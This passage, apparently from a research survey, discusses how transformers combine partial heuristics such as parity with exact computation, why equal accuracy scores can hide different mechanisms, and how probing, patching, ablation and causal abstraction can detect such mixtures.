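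PAA models keep using parity even after they learn to find the exact state. A plausible reason is that the later layers learn to find only the information that parity doesn't provide, so losing parity would immediately raise the loss. BERT's word-matching heads, which form early and later support more general behaviour, fit this explanation. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether training the model to rely less on parity would let it switch to AA.

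### Arithmetic rules that accumulate

The arithmetic rules in Pythia-6.9B also persist once formed, but they build up gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined 13 saved versions of the model, one every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The share of the final model's rule neurons that already followed the same type of rule as at the end of training rose steadily. Each version also had rule neurons that later dropped out, but the neurons it shared with the final model accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution on average.

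The researchers then looked for an earlier mechanism that the rules might have replaced. They repeated their ablation test on each version of the model, and removing the relevant rule neurons cut accuracy to nearly zero every time. If an independent mechanism had been present, the model should still have answered some problems correctly, so there was no sign of one from step 23,000 onwards. The experiment cannot show how the model handled the few problems it may have solved before then, because step 23,000 was the earliest version with good arithmetic.

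Nikankin and colleagues conjecture that the model may be "overfitting to early simple strategies". Their measurements show that early rules survive, but do not show that those rules prevent the model from learning a better method.

### The number representations a model starts with

A model's starting representations can determine whether it learns to compute the last digit of a sum exactly. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it got 94.44% of new sums right, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained version. The randomly initialized model had learned only the approximate size of the sum. It lacked the strong short waves that identify the last digit, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

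They then gave the smaller GPT-2-small the number embeddings of a pretrained model and kept them fixed, while all the other weights started at random. Its accuracy rose from 53.95% to 100% in each of five runs. The embeddings provided a useful representation of numbers, but the model still had to learn how to add. This is direct evidence that the starting embeddings matter. It does not show that the short waves caused the improvement, because pretrained embeddings also contain other information about numbers.

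Fu and colleagues studied how a model learns such representations from ordinary text. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers on ten billion tokens of web text, some of it altered, and tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the probe on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

| Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
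| At most one number in each stretch of text | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The models therefore learn about last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. The score rose smoothly during pretraining. It also depended on the optimiser, the method that turns the training signal into weight changes. A transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. The model trained on unaltered text later learned addition of six- and nine-digit numbers much faster than the one trained on randomly replaced numbers.

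Training on addition alone can produce the same representations if the numbers are long enough. With three digits per token, each token c of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching tokens of the two numbers, and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1000. The model has to drop the thousands, which makes the remainder part of the task. On numbers of up to nine digits, every run developed embeddings from which a probe could read the last digit almost perfectly.

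When every answer fitted in one token, the task involved no remainder, and the last digit never became readable in the embeddings. One of the two AdamW runs suddenly began to solve new sums, and the other never did. The outcome therefore varies between runs, but two runs per optimiser are too few to show how often each outcome occurs.

### When memorising gives way to generalising

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) provide the most direct evidence that two mechanisms can compete to develop first during training. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which a fixed table gives the probability of each next state from the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the researchers varied the number of different tables, K.

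A model can memorise the K tables, work out which one produced the sequence, and use it to predict the next state. Or it can look at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence, which works for tables it has never seen. All the models began by predicting from how often each state had occurred so far. This simpler, partial solution ignores order, as the one for parity does.

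With fewer than about 94 tables, the models memorised, and with more they learned the general method. At the boundary, each of 64 runs that differed only in random seed either learned the general method early or did not learn it within 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race. Suppose the model's prediction mixes those of two circuits, a and b:

p = θ · p_a + (1 − θ) · p_b

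where θ is the weight on circuit a. Training raises θ when circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than b does. A higher θ also weakens the training signal that reaches b, in proportion to 1 − θ. A small early lead can therefore grow until b stops improving, even if b would have been the better circuit in the end. More tables take longer to memorise, which gives the general method time to get ahead.

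The researchers tested this by changing how fast the model learned each circuit. Slowing the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the model which table was in use, raised it about tenfold. The slowdown affected only training, not what the network could compute, so its effect on the threshold is strong evidence that speed matters.

A model may later abandon the mechanism it learns first. With somewhat more than 94 tables, the models first generalised and later memorised, because memorising gave a lower loss on the training tables. By extrapolating how long memorisation takes, Gibson and colleagues estimate that a model trained on more than about 7,000 tables would keep the general method indefinitely. A second method gave a limit of about 5,000. They suggest that the limit reflects how many tables the network can store and retrieve. A simplified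 model supports this, since removing one layer from the part that retrieves the tables lowered its limit tenfold.

A similar competition might explain why GPT-2 sometimes learns AA and sometimes PAA, and why the order of the data can affect which one it learns. But the analogy is imperfect, because the general part of PAA uses parity rather than competing with it. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether learning parity early weakens the training signal for AA.

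### Steering the result

The interventions that worked changed what a model learned first, what it started with, or how fast its parts developed. A developer can tell AA and PAA apart after about 7% of training, so they could start several runs, keep those with the preferred mechanism and stop the rest. This requires knowing in advance which early sign to look for. Some of the other methods require even more knowledge. For example, strengthening the correct attention, as Gopalani and Hu did, requires already knowing where the model should attend.

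Supplying a partial feature can help or hinder learning. Pretrained number embeddings made exact addition learnable for GPT-2-small, whereas parity training steered Pythia away from AA, the mechanism that tends to generalise better. This may be because good number embeddings make the rest of addition easier, while a PAA model that has learned parity must still learn a merging step, which is hard to learn reliably.

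More varied data can also make a model more likely to learn a general method, as in the Markov chain experiments, but only if the variety makes memorising slower or harder. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues think that better performance may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, rather than adjustments to a finished model's activations. They leave open whether regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, would keep the model from settling on the rules it learns early in training.

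## Why high accuracy hides a mixture, and where the mixture fails

A developer who wants to keep the best of several training runs cannot choose it by test accuracy alone. Models with different mechanisms often get almost the same score and behave differently only on inputs that the test hardly covers.

### What an average leaves out

A test score is a weighted average. If the test inputs fall into several regions, then

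accuracy = Σᵣ wᵣ · aᵣ

where wᵣ is the share of the test inputs in region r and aᵣ is the model's accuracy there. Suppose a heuristic settles the answer on 95% of inputs and leaves two equally likely candidates on the other 5%. A model that uses the heuristic and then guesses scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%. A complete algorithm would score 100%, so the missing completing step costs only 2.5 points. Sums in which a carry depends on more than the next column form a region of this kind.

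The score therefore depends on the test inputs as well as the model. If half of the test came from the hard region, the same model would score 75%. If a region contains only one input in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs will miss it more than a third of the time.

Averaging over the positions in a sequence can hide failures too. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track states over 100 steps and measured accuracy as the share of all 100 states that a model got right. A model could score 99% and still get the last state wrong every time, even though that is the only state that depends on the whole sequence.

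Even a perfect score is not enough to identify the mechanism, because two procedures can give the same answer to every question in the test. Ordinary addition and "quus", for example, give the same answer whenever both numbers are below 57.

### One hundred models with the same score

The clearest evidence that equal scores can hide different behaviour comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier, from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that produces the label. They then tested the copies on HANS, where judging by shared words often gives the wrong label.

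| Test pairs | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, swapped roles | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, added phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last three rows cover pairs where the right answer is "non-entailment". Guessing randomly between the two labels would get about half of them right, so a copy that scored 0% was applying a wrong rule consistently.

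The copies also agreed on most individual MNLI examples, with two copies choosing the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on another 526. Two copies disagreed on about 7% of examples on average, but their scores never differed by more than 1.2 points because each was right on some examples that the other got wrong.

Comparing trained copies of a model reveals a heuristic only where some copies have learned to override it. All 100 copies failed on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail "The senators helped the managers", so comparing them does not expose this weakness. The subnetworks that Bhaskar and colleagues cut out of a single BERT did override a heuristic, to different degrees.

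McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, so small accidents decide which set training reaches. A later result supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by whether their weights could be connected by a path along which the loss never rose much. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the copies by their HANS scores on word-overlap pairs.

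### Changing method from input to input

A single model can also use different methods on different inputs, and its average score combines their results. Zhang and Ma (2026) studied this in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* by training transformers of 44 to 612 million parameters on RouteBench, a set of prediction problems. In each problem, the model sees 32 examples, each with 24 input numbers and a result, and must predict the result for a new input.

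The problems come in several types, each best solved by a different statistical method. When only two to four of the 24 numbers matter, the best method gives most numbers a weight of zero. When some results are outliers, the best method discounts them. For other types, it is best to keep all the weights small or to copy the results of the most similar examples. All the types have the same format, and no labels distinguish them during training.

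Zhang and Ma matched each of a model's answers to the method that gave the closest answer. They used an F1 score to measure how often this was the best method for the problem's type. The score penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 100. It was 56.4 for the smallest model, 84.1 for the one with 306 million parameters and 85.8 for the largest.

Another experiment replaced part of the 306-million-parameter model's middle-layer activations with those from a problem of a different type. In 73.8% of cases, the model's answer moved closest to the method suited to that type. Activations from a random problem had this effect only 18.7% of the time. Answer quality stayed at 96.7% of its original level, so the apparent method changed with almost no effect on the score.

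This small loss also gives reason to doubt that the model switched methods completely. On problems where few numbers matter, the method that keeps all weights small has an error of 0.375, compared with 0.149 for the best method. A full switch should have raised the error far more than the 0.012 that Zhang and Ma measured, so the replacement probably moved most answers only part of the way. In another test, they gradually increased the share of outliers, and the 167-million-parameter model shifted smoothly from one method to the other. This fits a blend of methods at least as well as a switch, and Zhang and Ma do not claim that the model has a discrete switch.

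The match was weakest where the model's answer was almost as close to a second method as to the closest one. F1 was 66.3 in the quarter of problems where the difference in closeness was smallest and 94.8 in the quarter where it was largest. The model may choose worse when the difference is small, or the closest method may be a poor guide to what it did. The answers alone are not enough to tell which.

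The 306-million-parameter model, which combines methods, was no more fragile than the best single method when Zhang and Ma changed the format, the order of the examples and the mix of problem types. Its error rose by 16%, from 0.167 to 0.194, while the single method's error rose by 23%.

### Length cutoffs in the permutation models

For models that track shuffled objects, average accuracy can hide failures on long sequences. Li and colleagues found that these models were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to that of their training sequences, and that accuracy dropped quickly beyond it. They defined a model's length cutoff as the length at which its accuracy falls below 98%.

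In AA models, which merge actions into complete states, accuracy on parity and on the exact state falls below 98% at the same sequence length. PAA models, which compute parity separately, stay accurate on parity at lengths where their accuracy on the exact state has already dropped below that level. At those lengths, a PAA model still rules out half of the possible orders, but it picks the wrong one from the rest more often as the sequence grows.

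AA models also tend to have longer cutoffs. On short sequences, however, AA and PAA models can be indistinguishable by accuracy. In the five GPT-2 runs where Li and colleagues lengthened the training sequences in stages, every model tracked both parity and state perfectly after the stage with 25 actions. When the sequences grew to 50 actions, the two AA models extended their tracking to the new length, but the three PAA models did not.

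### Why tracking stops where it does

Judging by an ideal scan, a lack of layers doesn't explain a cutoff near 100 actions. Such a scan needs only seven layers for 100 actions, and the 12 layers of Pythia-160M could cover 4,096.

Trained models do not follow the count this closely. The table shows the best accuracy from 20 runs in Liu and colleagues' experiments with 100 actions, for all rearrangements of five objects (S₅) and for only the even ones (A₅).

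| Layers | S₅ | A₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 28.4% | 98.8% |
| 7 | 32.8% | 100% |
| 9 | 86.3% | 100% |
| 12 | 97.2% | 100% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 100% |

On A₅, six layers handled more than the 64 actions that a scan merging only pairs would cover. On S₅, the models needed almost twice the theoretical depth, so a 12-layer model may have little depth to spare. The experiments used more kinds of action for S₅ than for A₅, which may explain some of the gap.

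Depth does not fully explain the cutoffs. AA and PAA models with the same number of layers have different cutoffs, and parity has a cutoff in PAA models even though they compute it in their early layers.

Another possible cause is that the model has never seen positions beyond the training length. Liu and colleagues tested this on parity by randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the model saw every position in the longer tests. Accuracy on longer sequences improved but was still not perfect, and removing the position information had a similar effect, so unfamiliar positions are only part of the problem. They also cannot explain why the PAA models had difficulty with 50 actions, because the training included those sequences.

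The structure of a scan may also cause failures on longer sequences. To cover more than 128 actions, a model needs an eighth merge, which collects information from 128 positions back. Training on sequences of 100 actions never teaches this merge because no position is that far back. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so learning the first seven merges does not teach it the eighth. Even a perfectly learned scan should therefore fail soon after 128 actions, but this does not explain earlier failures.

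The completing step is the most likely cause of the early failures in PAA models. It fails first, and it may rely partly on memorised cases. Longer sequences require more merges, so an unreliable merge has more chances to go wrong. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring which merges fail.

### When the odd-or-even count itself fails

Transformers can also fail at parity on sequences of ordinary length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to report whether the number of ones in a sequence of zeros and ones was odd or even. In training, ones and zeros were equally likely. Accuracy fell when ones were much rarer or more common in the test.

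Liu and colleagues suspected that the models first count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd or even. In 100 random binary digits, the number of ones is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, so training includes few examples with other counts at that length. Accuracy was worse for unusual counts, as this explanation predicts, but they did not confirm that the models carry out these two steps internally.

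Longer sequences also make the count harder to read. If an attention head averages over all earlier positions, an extra 1 changes the average by 1/100 after 100 digits but by only 1/200 after 200. This may be why PAA models also eventually fail at parity.

The model seems to compute parity from a count of the 1s, although switching between "odd" and "even" at each 1 would be enough. If the training data does not cover enough counts, the learned rule works only on inputs like those seen in training.

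### What kind of error each failure leaves

A mixed mechanism can fail in its narrowing step, in its completing step, or because the two steps disagree. In the earlier shuffling example, the right order was CBA, the only odd order that ends in A. The table shows the errors to expect in that example and in 36 + 59 = 95, where we treat estimating the rough size as the narrowing step.

| What fails | Shuffled objects | Addition |
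|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | BCA (right last object, wrong parity) | 85 or 105 (right last digit, wrong size) |
| Completing | BAC or ACB (right parity, wrong last object) | 94 or 96 (right size, wrong last digit) |
| Agreement between the two | Looks like one of the errors above | No number fits both, for instance a size of 86 to 94 and a last digit of 5 |

GPT-2-XL made errors of the first two kinds when Zhou and colleagues filtered out one kind of wave or the other. The PAA models make completing errors without any intervention, on sequences between their two cutoffs.

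Disagreement is easy to miss in the shuffling task because every combination of parity and last object fits exactly one order. When Li and colleagues created such a conflict in their patching experiment, the models still produced a valid order, but it was wrong for both sequences. The same kind of conflict can make a model's sum ten too low or ten too high.

Real errors may not fit these patterns cleanly. Merging in a PAA model depends on parity, so a parity error in the middle of the sequence could also make the complement wrong. Some errors also match a pattern by chance. If an AA model's wrong answers were spread evenly over the other five orders, two in five would still have the right parity. A completing error can therefore be recognised only over many inputs, when nearly all the wrong answers have the right parity.

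By contrast, a complete but fallible rule is wrong almost every time on a whole class of inputs, as in the BERT copies that labelled every swapped-role pair "entailment".

### Models that reuse the same step

If separate weights for each merge limit a transformer, it might help to reuse the same weights, as recurrent networks do when they apply one update rule to every input. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared the two designs in more than 200,000 training runs, mostly on adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division. Training on one sequence length improved the recurrent networks' accuracy at other lengths, but it did little for the transformers and sometimes made them less accurate. The more a model shared what it learned between lengths, the better it handled lengths beyond its training.

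These results do not fit well with a clean scan, which would use the same early merges for sequences of every length. The tasks may explain the difference, since a transformer can add remainders by counting, without a scan. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. If so, accuracy within the training range is an average over several mechanisms, none of which will necessarily work at the next length.

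In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a similar ability to reuse weights. The models had to report which coloured ball each of five people held after a series of swaps. Some had ordinary layers, while others applied the same layer or block of layers once for each swap. All were trained on problems with 2 to 10 swaps. The table shows how often they got all five balls right on longer problems.

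| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 separate layers | 28.1% | 0% |
| 12 separate layers, wider | 38.1% | 0% |
| 1 repeated layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| 1 repeated layer, with absolute positions | 18.0% | 0% |
| 4 repeated layers, wider | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The models with seven separate layers and with one repeated layer all scored 100% within the training range. So did the version with absolute positions, which labels each token with its place in the sequence, but the advantage of repetition then mostly disappeared. When each swap was written as several words instead of a single token, the model needed absolute positions to learn the task at all, and it solved only 0.3% of the problems with 11 to 19 swaps.

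Reusing a layer delayed the failure but did not prevent it, and every model was close to chance at 40 to 80 swaps. The repeated computation itself must work less well when it runs for longer than it did in training, because small independent errors cannot explain the drop in accuracy. If the model with one repeated layer had a fixed probability of making a mistake at each swap, its 90.6% accuracy at about 15 swaps would imply about 82% at 30, far above the 4.6% it achieved at 20 to 40. The scores do not show whether the models still got the parity right after they lost the exact state.

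A model called DeltaNet extrapolated much further. It keeps a memory and multiplies it by a matrix at each token:

A = I − β · k · kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the model computes the unit vector k and the strength β from the current token. Setting β = 2 reflects the memory along k. If the memory holds two values and k = (1, −1)/√2, this reflection swaps them exactly. Setting β = 1 instead replaces both with their average, which erases the difference between them. The original DeltaNet limited β to between 0 and 1, so it could not perform an exact swap.

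In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained both versions and a transformer, each with 280 million parameters, on records of Python sessions. The commands rearranged the values of five variables, and occasional print statements revealed part of the result. The longest training sessions had 64 commands, with at least one print statement every eight commands. On sessions with 128 commands and a print statement only every 16, only the version that allows β up to 2 tracked the values reliably in all five runs.

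In the successful model, one head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2. Gradually restricting that head to the old range sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. This model seems to have learned a general procedure without a separate parity step.

DeltaNet avoids the weakest part of PAA because its merging operation is built in rather than learned. Multiplying the matrices for two stretches of input gives their combined effect on the memory, and the result is the same however the matrices are grouped. A computer can therefore process the sequence in parallel. Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking a state indefinitely normally requires processing the inputs one after another during training, but their argument concerns arbitrary update rules, and DeltaNet allows only a restricted kind. They also argue that repeating layers only raises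 the depth limit, because the state still has to move up to a later layer with each update.

Built-in merging also has limits. Siems and colleagues point out that real programs often don't show what happened, for example when a command swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The model then has to track the probability of each possible state. They construct sequences on which a linear memory of those probabilities shrinks exponentially towards zero, and show that models with this kind of memory can do worse here than recurrent networks with nonlinear updates. Recurrent networks also have trouble with some formats. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, they did not extrapolate when they had to read the whole input before writing out the running totals, probably because their memory could not hold the entire input.

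An ordinary transformer can extrapolate if it writes down each intermediate state and can read it back. Liu and colleagues trained one this way, with attention that favours recent tokens, and it remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences and unusual counts, as did an LSTM. But writing out every state takes many more steps, so the transformer loses the speed of a parallel shortcut.

### The cost of a shortcut when the task changes

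A shortcut can also make later learning harder. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained BERT models on three similar tasks, one after another, and compared them with ALBERT, a version of BERT that repeats the same layer. Each problem is a chain of statements in scrambled order, and each statement defines a new variable from the previous variable in the chain. In each task, a variable can have only two values, and a statement either keeps the previous value or switches it. The last value therefore depends on whether the number of switches is odd or even.

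Both models learned the first task perfectly on chains of four variables, the length used in training. On the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, BERT was right about half the time, the same as guessing, while ALBERT remained accurate. ALBERT also learned the second and third tasks faster than the first. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs never learned the new tasks.

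Redman and colleagues found a possible reason in the attention patterns of smaller, six-layer versions of the models. In ALBERT, each statement mostly attended to the one before it in the chain, as a step-by-step solution would require. In BERT's later layers, all the statements attended to a single token in the first statement. ALBERT's pattern carried over to a new task, which may explain its faster learning. The researchers did not change the attention to test this, so the link is still a hypothesis. The number of parameters is an unlikely explanation, because in earlier work a BERT reduced to about ALBERT's size could not learn even problems of the training length.

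Reusing weights did not protect ALBERT from forgetting. After training on a new task, its accuracy on the old ones fell to almost zero, as did BERT's. Mixing in just 1% of the earlier examples prevented nearly all of this loss in both models, so forgetting was not specific to the shortcut.

The weakness was clearest when the models had to combine what they had learned. Redman and colleagues made the tasks overlap and tested the smaller models on chains that moved between them. After learning the tasks separately, ALBERT was right about 35% of the time on the fifth variable, slightly better than chance. Replaying old examples raised this to nearly 60%, still well below the 85% it reached when trained on the combined task from the start.

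The researchers then tried training on chains that gradually joined the old tasks to the new ones. ALBERT did about as well as with full training on the combined task, but BERT did worse than it had with full training. They conclude that BERT's first training had entrenched the shortcut. BERT's better result with full training supports this, because in that case it had not learned the separate tasks first. The experiment covers only small models and very short chains, so it does not show how strong the effect would be in a large language model.

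## How to detect a mixture inside a model

Models with equal scores can work differently, so a researcher who suspects a mixed mechanism has to examine the kinds of errors the model makes and its internal computation. Of the five tests in the table, scoring partial answers requires only the model's output, and the other four require access to its internals.

| Test | Result that points to a mixture | How it can mislead |
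|---|---|---|
| Score the partial answer and the full answer separately | The partial answer stays right where the full answer fails | Some ordinary mistakes also leave the partial answer right |
| Probe each layer for both | The partial answer becomes readable several layers earlier | A probe can read information that the model does not use |
| Patch between inputs that share the partial answer, then between inputs that do not | The two kinds of pair behave differently, and some patched answers combine properties of both inputs | A wrong guess about the heuristic sorts the pairs badly and hides the difference |
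| Ablate the suspected part | The errors have the form that the hypothesis predicts | Other components may take over, or the damage may be general |
| Prune the model with several random seeds | Subnetworks that score alike on familiar inputs differ on unfamiliar ones | Circuits that look different may compute the same thing |

### A worked example

In an invented example, a 12-layer transformer reads a list of moves by a chess king and has to name the square where the king ends up. The king moves one square at a time, and a straight move changes the colour of its square while a diagonal move doesn't. Counting the straight moves therefore gives the colour of the final square, which rules out half of the board. A researcher suspects that the model finds the colour this way and separately adds up the moves to estimate the position. If the estimate fell between e4 and f4, the model would then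 use the colour to choose between them.

After 20 moves, the length used in training, the model always gives the right square. After 30 moves, it gives the right square 40% of the time and a square of the right colour 99% of the time. Of the 63 wrong squares, 31 have the right colour, so evenly scattered errors would leave the colour right only about 70% of the time. The colour seems to stay correct when the rest of the answer is wrong, as parity does in the PAA models, but a model with no colour step could get the same scores. If it tracked the position exactly except for sometimes missing a diagonal move, its answer would be one diagonal step off and would still have the right colour.

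Probes can help distinguish these explanations. If the model works out the square all at once, the colour and the square should become readable at about the same layer. Here, a probe can read the colour from layer 3 onwards but the square only from layer 9.

The delay between the colour and the square is the evidence of a mixture, because any model that knows the square also has the information needed to work out its colour. Li and colleagues found that some AA models encode parity in their last layer, so a researcher who probed only that layer would wrongly conclude that these models used the heuristic.

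A probe can also miss a heuristic. Suppose the model stores whether the row number is odd and whether the column number is odd. The colour depends on whether these two properties match, which no weighted sum of the two can express. A linear probe for the colour would fail, although later layers could easily compute it.

For the patching test, the researcher takes a list of moves that begins with a step up and ends on e4, then makes two copies, changing only the first move. One copy begins with a step down and ends on e2, which has the same colour as e4. The other begins with a diagonal step down and left and ends on d2, which has the opposite colour.

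The researcher runs the model on each copy and, at layer 5, replaces the activation at the first move with the one from the original list. By that layer, the colour has reached the final position in the input, but the estimate of the king's position has not. For the copy that ends on e2, this replacement should bring the answer back to e4. For the copy that ends on d2, the estimate should return to e4, but the colour should still be that of d2. The model should therefore name a neighbour of e4 such as e5 or f4, where neither list ends. A model that did not compute the colour and the estimate separately would be unlikely to give that answer.

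Averaging over both kinds of pair would hide this result and show only a partial recovery. Sorting the pairs by the wrong feature, such as whether the final row is odd, would do the same.

The last step is ablation. The researcher takes four early attention heads that attend mostly to straight steps and replaces their output with its average over many lists. If these heads supply the colour, the errors should be one straight step from the right square. Errors scattered across the board would show only that the heads affect the answer somehow. Removing the heads that gather the position should instead produce squares of the right colour in the wrong part of the board. Zhou and colleagues produced such a pair of opposite errors when they applied frequency filters to a model doing addition. As a control, the researcher also removes four other heads from the same layers.

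If removing the heads changes nothing, they may still have supplied the colour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite earlier findings that backup heads contribute more when researchers remove important ones. Removing several candidate heads together makes it less likely that backups will hide the effect.

### Comparing pruned circuits

The BERT subnetworks scored alike on familiar sentence pairs but differently on counterexamples, which showed that one model can contain several partial solutions. This evidence came from the subnetworks' behaviour, and comparing only their components could have been misleading.

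Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different connections do different things. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each input consisted of five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers grouped the words by how often they occur in the training text and searched for a separate circuit for each group. They added a control group that mixed common and rare words and repeated every search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

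The circuits differed from group to group, and those for rare words were larger, but a circuit found with one group of words generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one group found different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The differences between groups therefore don't show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

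To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the trained models, and the circuits in those six differed in both connections and function. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, though that result does not rule out differences inside a single component or between positions in the text.

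When testing a circuit, some studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the search did not select. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a single circuit implements a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using sums, questions about which object is in which box, or an equal mixture of both. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

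| Circuit found using | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits hardly work on each other's task, so the model uses largely different mechanisms for the two tasks. The third circuit works on both tasks and shows no sign of combining two mechanisms. 98% of its connections are also in at least one of the other circuits.

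Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found for one variant of a task, such as adding two numbers, also works on another variant, such as adding three. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. Testing a circuit on other variants of its task is therefore a useful addition to testing it on unfamiliar inputs.

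### Causal abstraction

The patching test in the chess example checks a few predictions. Causal abstraction extends this to a complete hypothesis about how the model works. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, made up of variables and the rules that connect them. For the chess king, the variables would be the colour and the estimated position, and a rule would combine them into a square. The researcher then matches each variable to some part of the network's activations.

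The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher takes a base input and a source input, then runs the base input with one variable set to the value it has for the source. They do this in the causal model by calculation and in the network by patching the matching activations. If the hypothesis is right, the two should give the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions in which their answers match.

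A network may spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the activations that places the variable in a fixed number of directions. It adjusts the rotation until patching those directions changes the answer as the causal model predicts.

Because DAS learns the match, the researcher has to limit how flexible the match is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that with unrestricted non-linear maps, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Its experiments reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks. Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions avoids this problem but may miss information that a network stores in a non-linear form.

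An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. If 70% of interventions succeed, the hypothesis may be roughly right for every input, exactly right for some inputs, or misleading. An early paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), looked for the largest set of inputs among which every intervention succeeds. This method is very strict, because two inputs can't be in the same set if a single intervention between them fails.

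In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) instead allow different causal models for different inputs. They trained the smallest GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, written X + Y + Z, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had only the total. Between those layers, no hypothesis about which two numbers it added first was fully accurate, though X + Y fitted best.

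A combined causal model divides the inputs among several hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that the language model adds X and Y first, and another that it adds Y and Z first. Inputs that fit neither go to a trivial model, which describes no intermediate step and so cannot be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues define a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs outside the trivial model, and its faithfulness as its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A researcher can always make a hypothesis more faithful by applying it to fewer inputs.

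They divide the inputs with a greedy procedure:

1. Choose a minimum IIA, such as 95%.
2. For each hypothesis, collect as many unassigned inputs as possible while keeping the IIA at or above the minimum.
3. Assign the largest collection to its hypothesis.
4. Repeat until no hypothesis fits any of the remaining inputs.

When high faithfulness was required, combined hypotheses explained more inputs than any of their parts did. The gain was clearest on a second task, working out whether 64 short logical expressions were true or false. When the required IIA was 100%, single hypotheses explained at most about half of the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. When it was 80%, each single hypothesis already explained every input, so combining them made no difference.

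This method suits a model that uses different procedures for different inputs. It suits the PAA models less well, because they use parity and merging on every input. A single causal model with one variable for each part would describe them better. The greedy procedure also groups inputs by which interventions succeeded, so the groups may not reflect a difference in how the network computes. Adding more hypotheses makes a good fit by chance more likely, especially with only 64 inputs.

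### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) used DAS to compare heuristic and exact explanations of the same behaviour. They asked seven models, versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters and of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, which of two lengths or weights was larger. An exact method would convert both to the same unit. A heuristic might look only at the numbers or only at the units. These two heuristics give opposite answers for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is more than 1.2 but a metre is more than a centimetre.

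The right answer depends on what they call the quantity margin,

M = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

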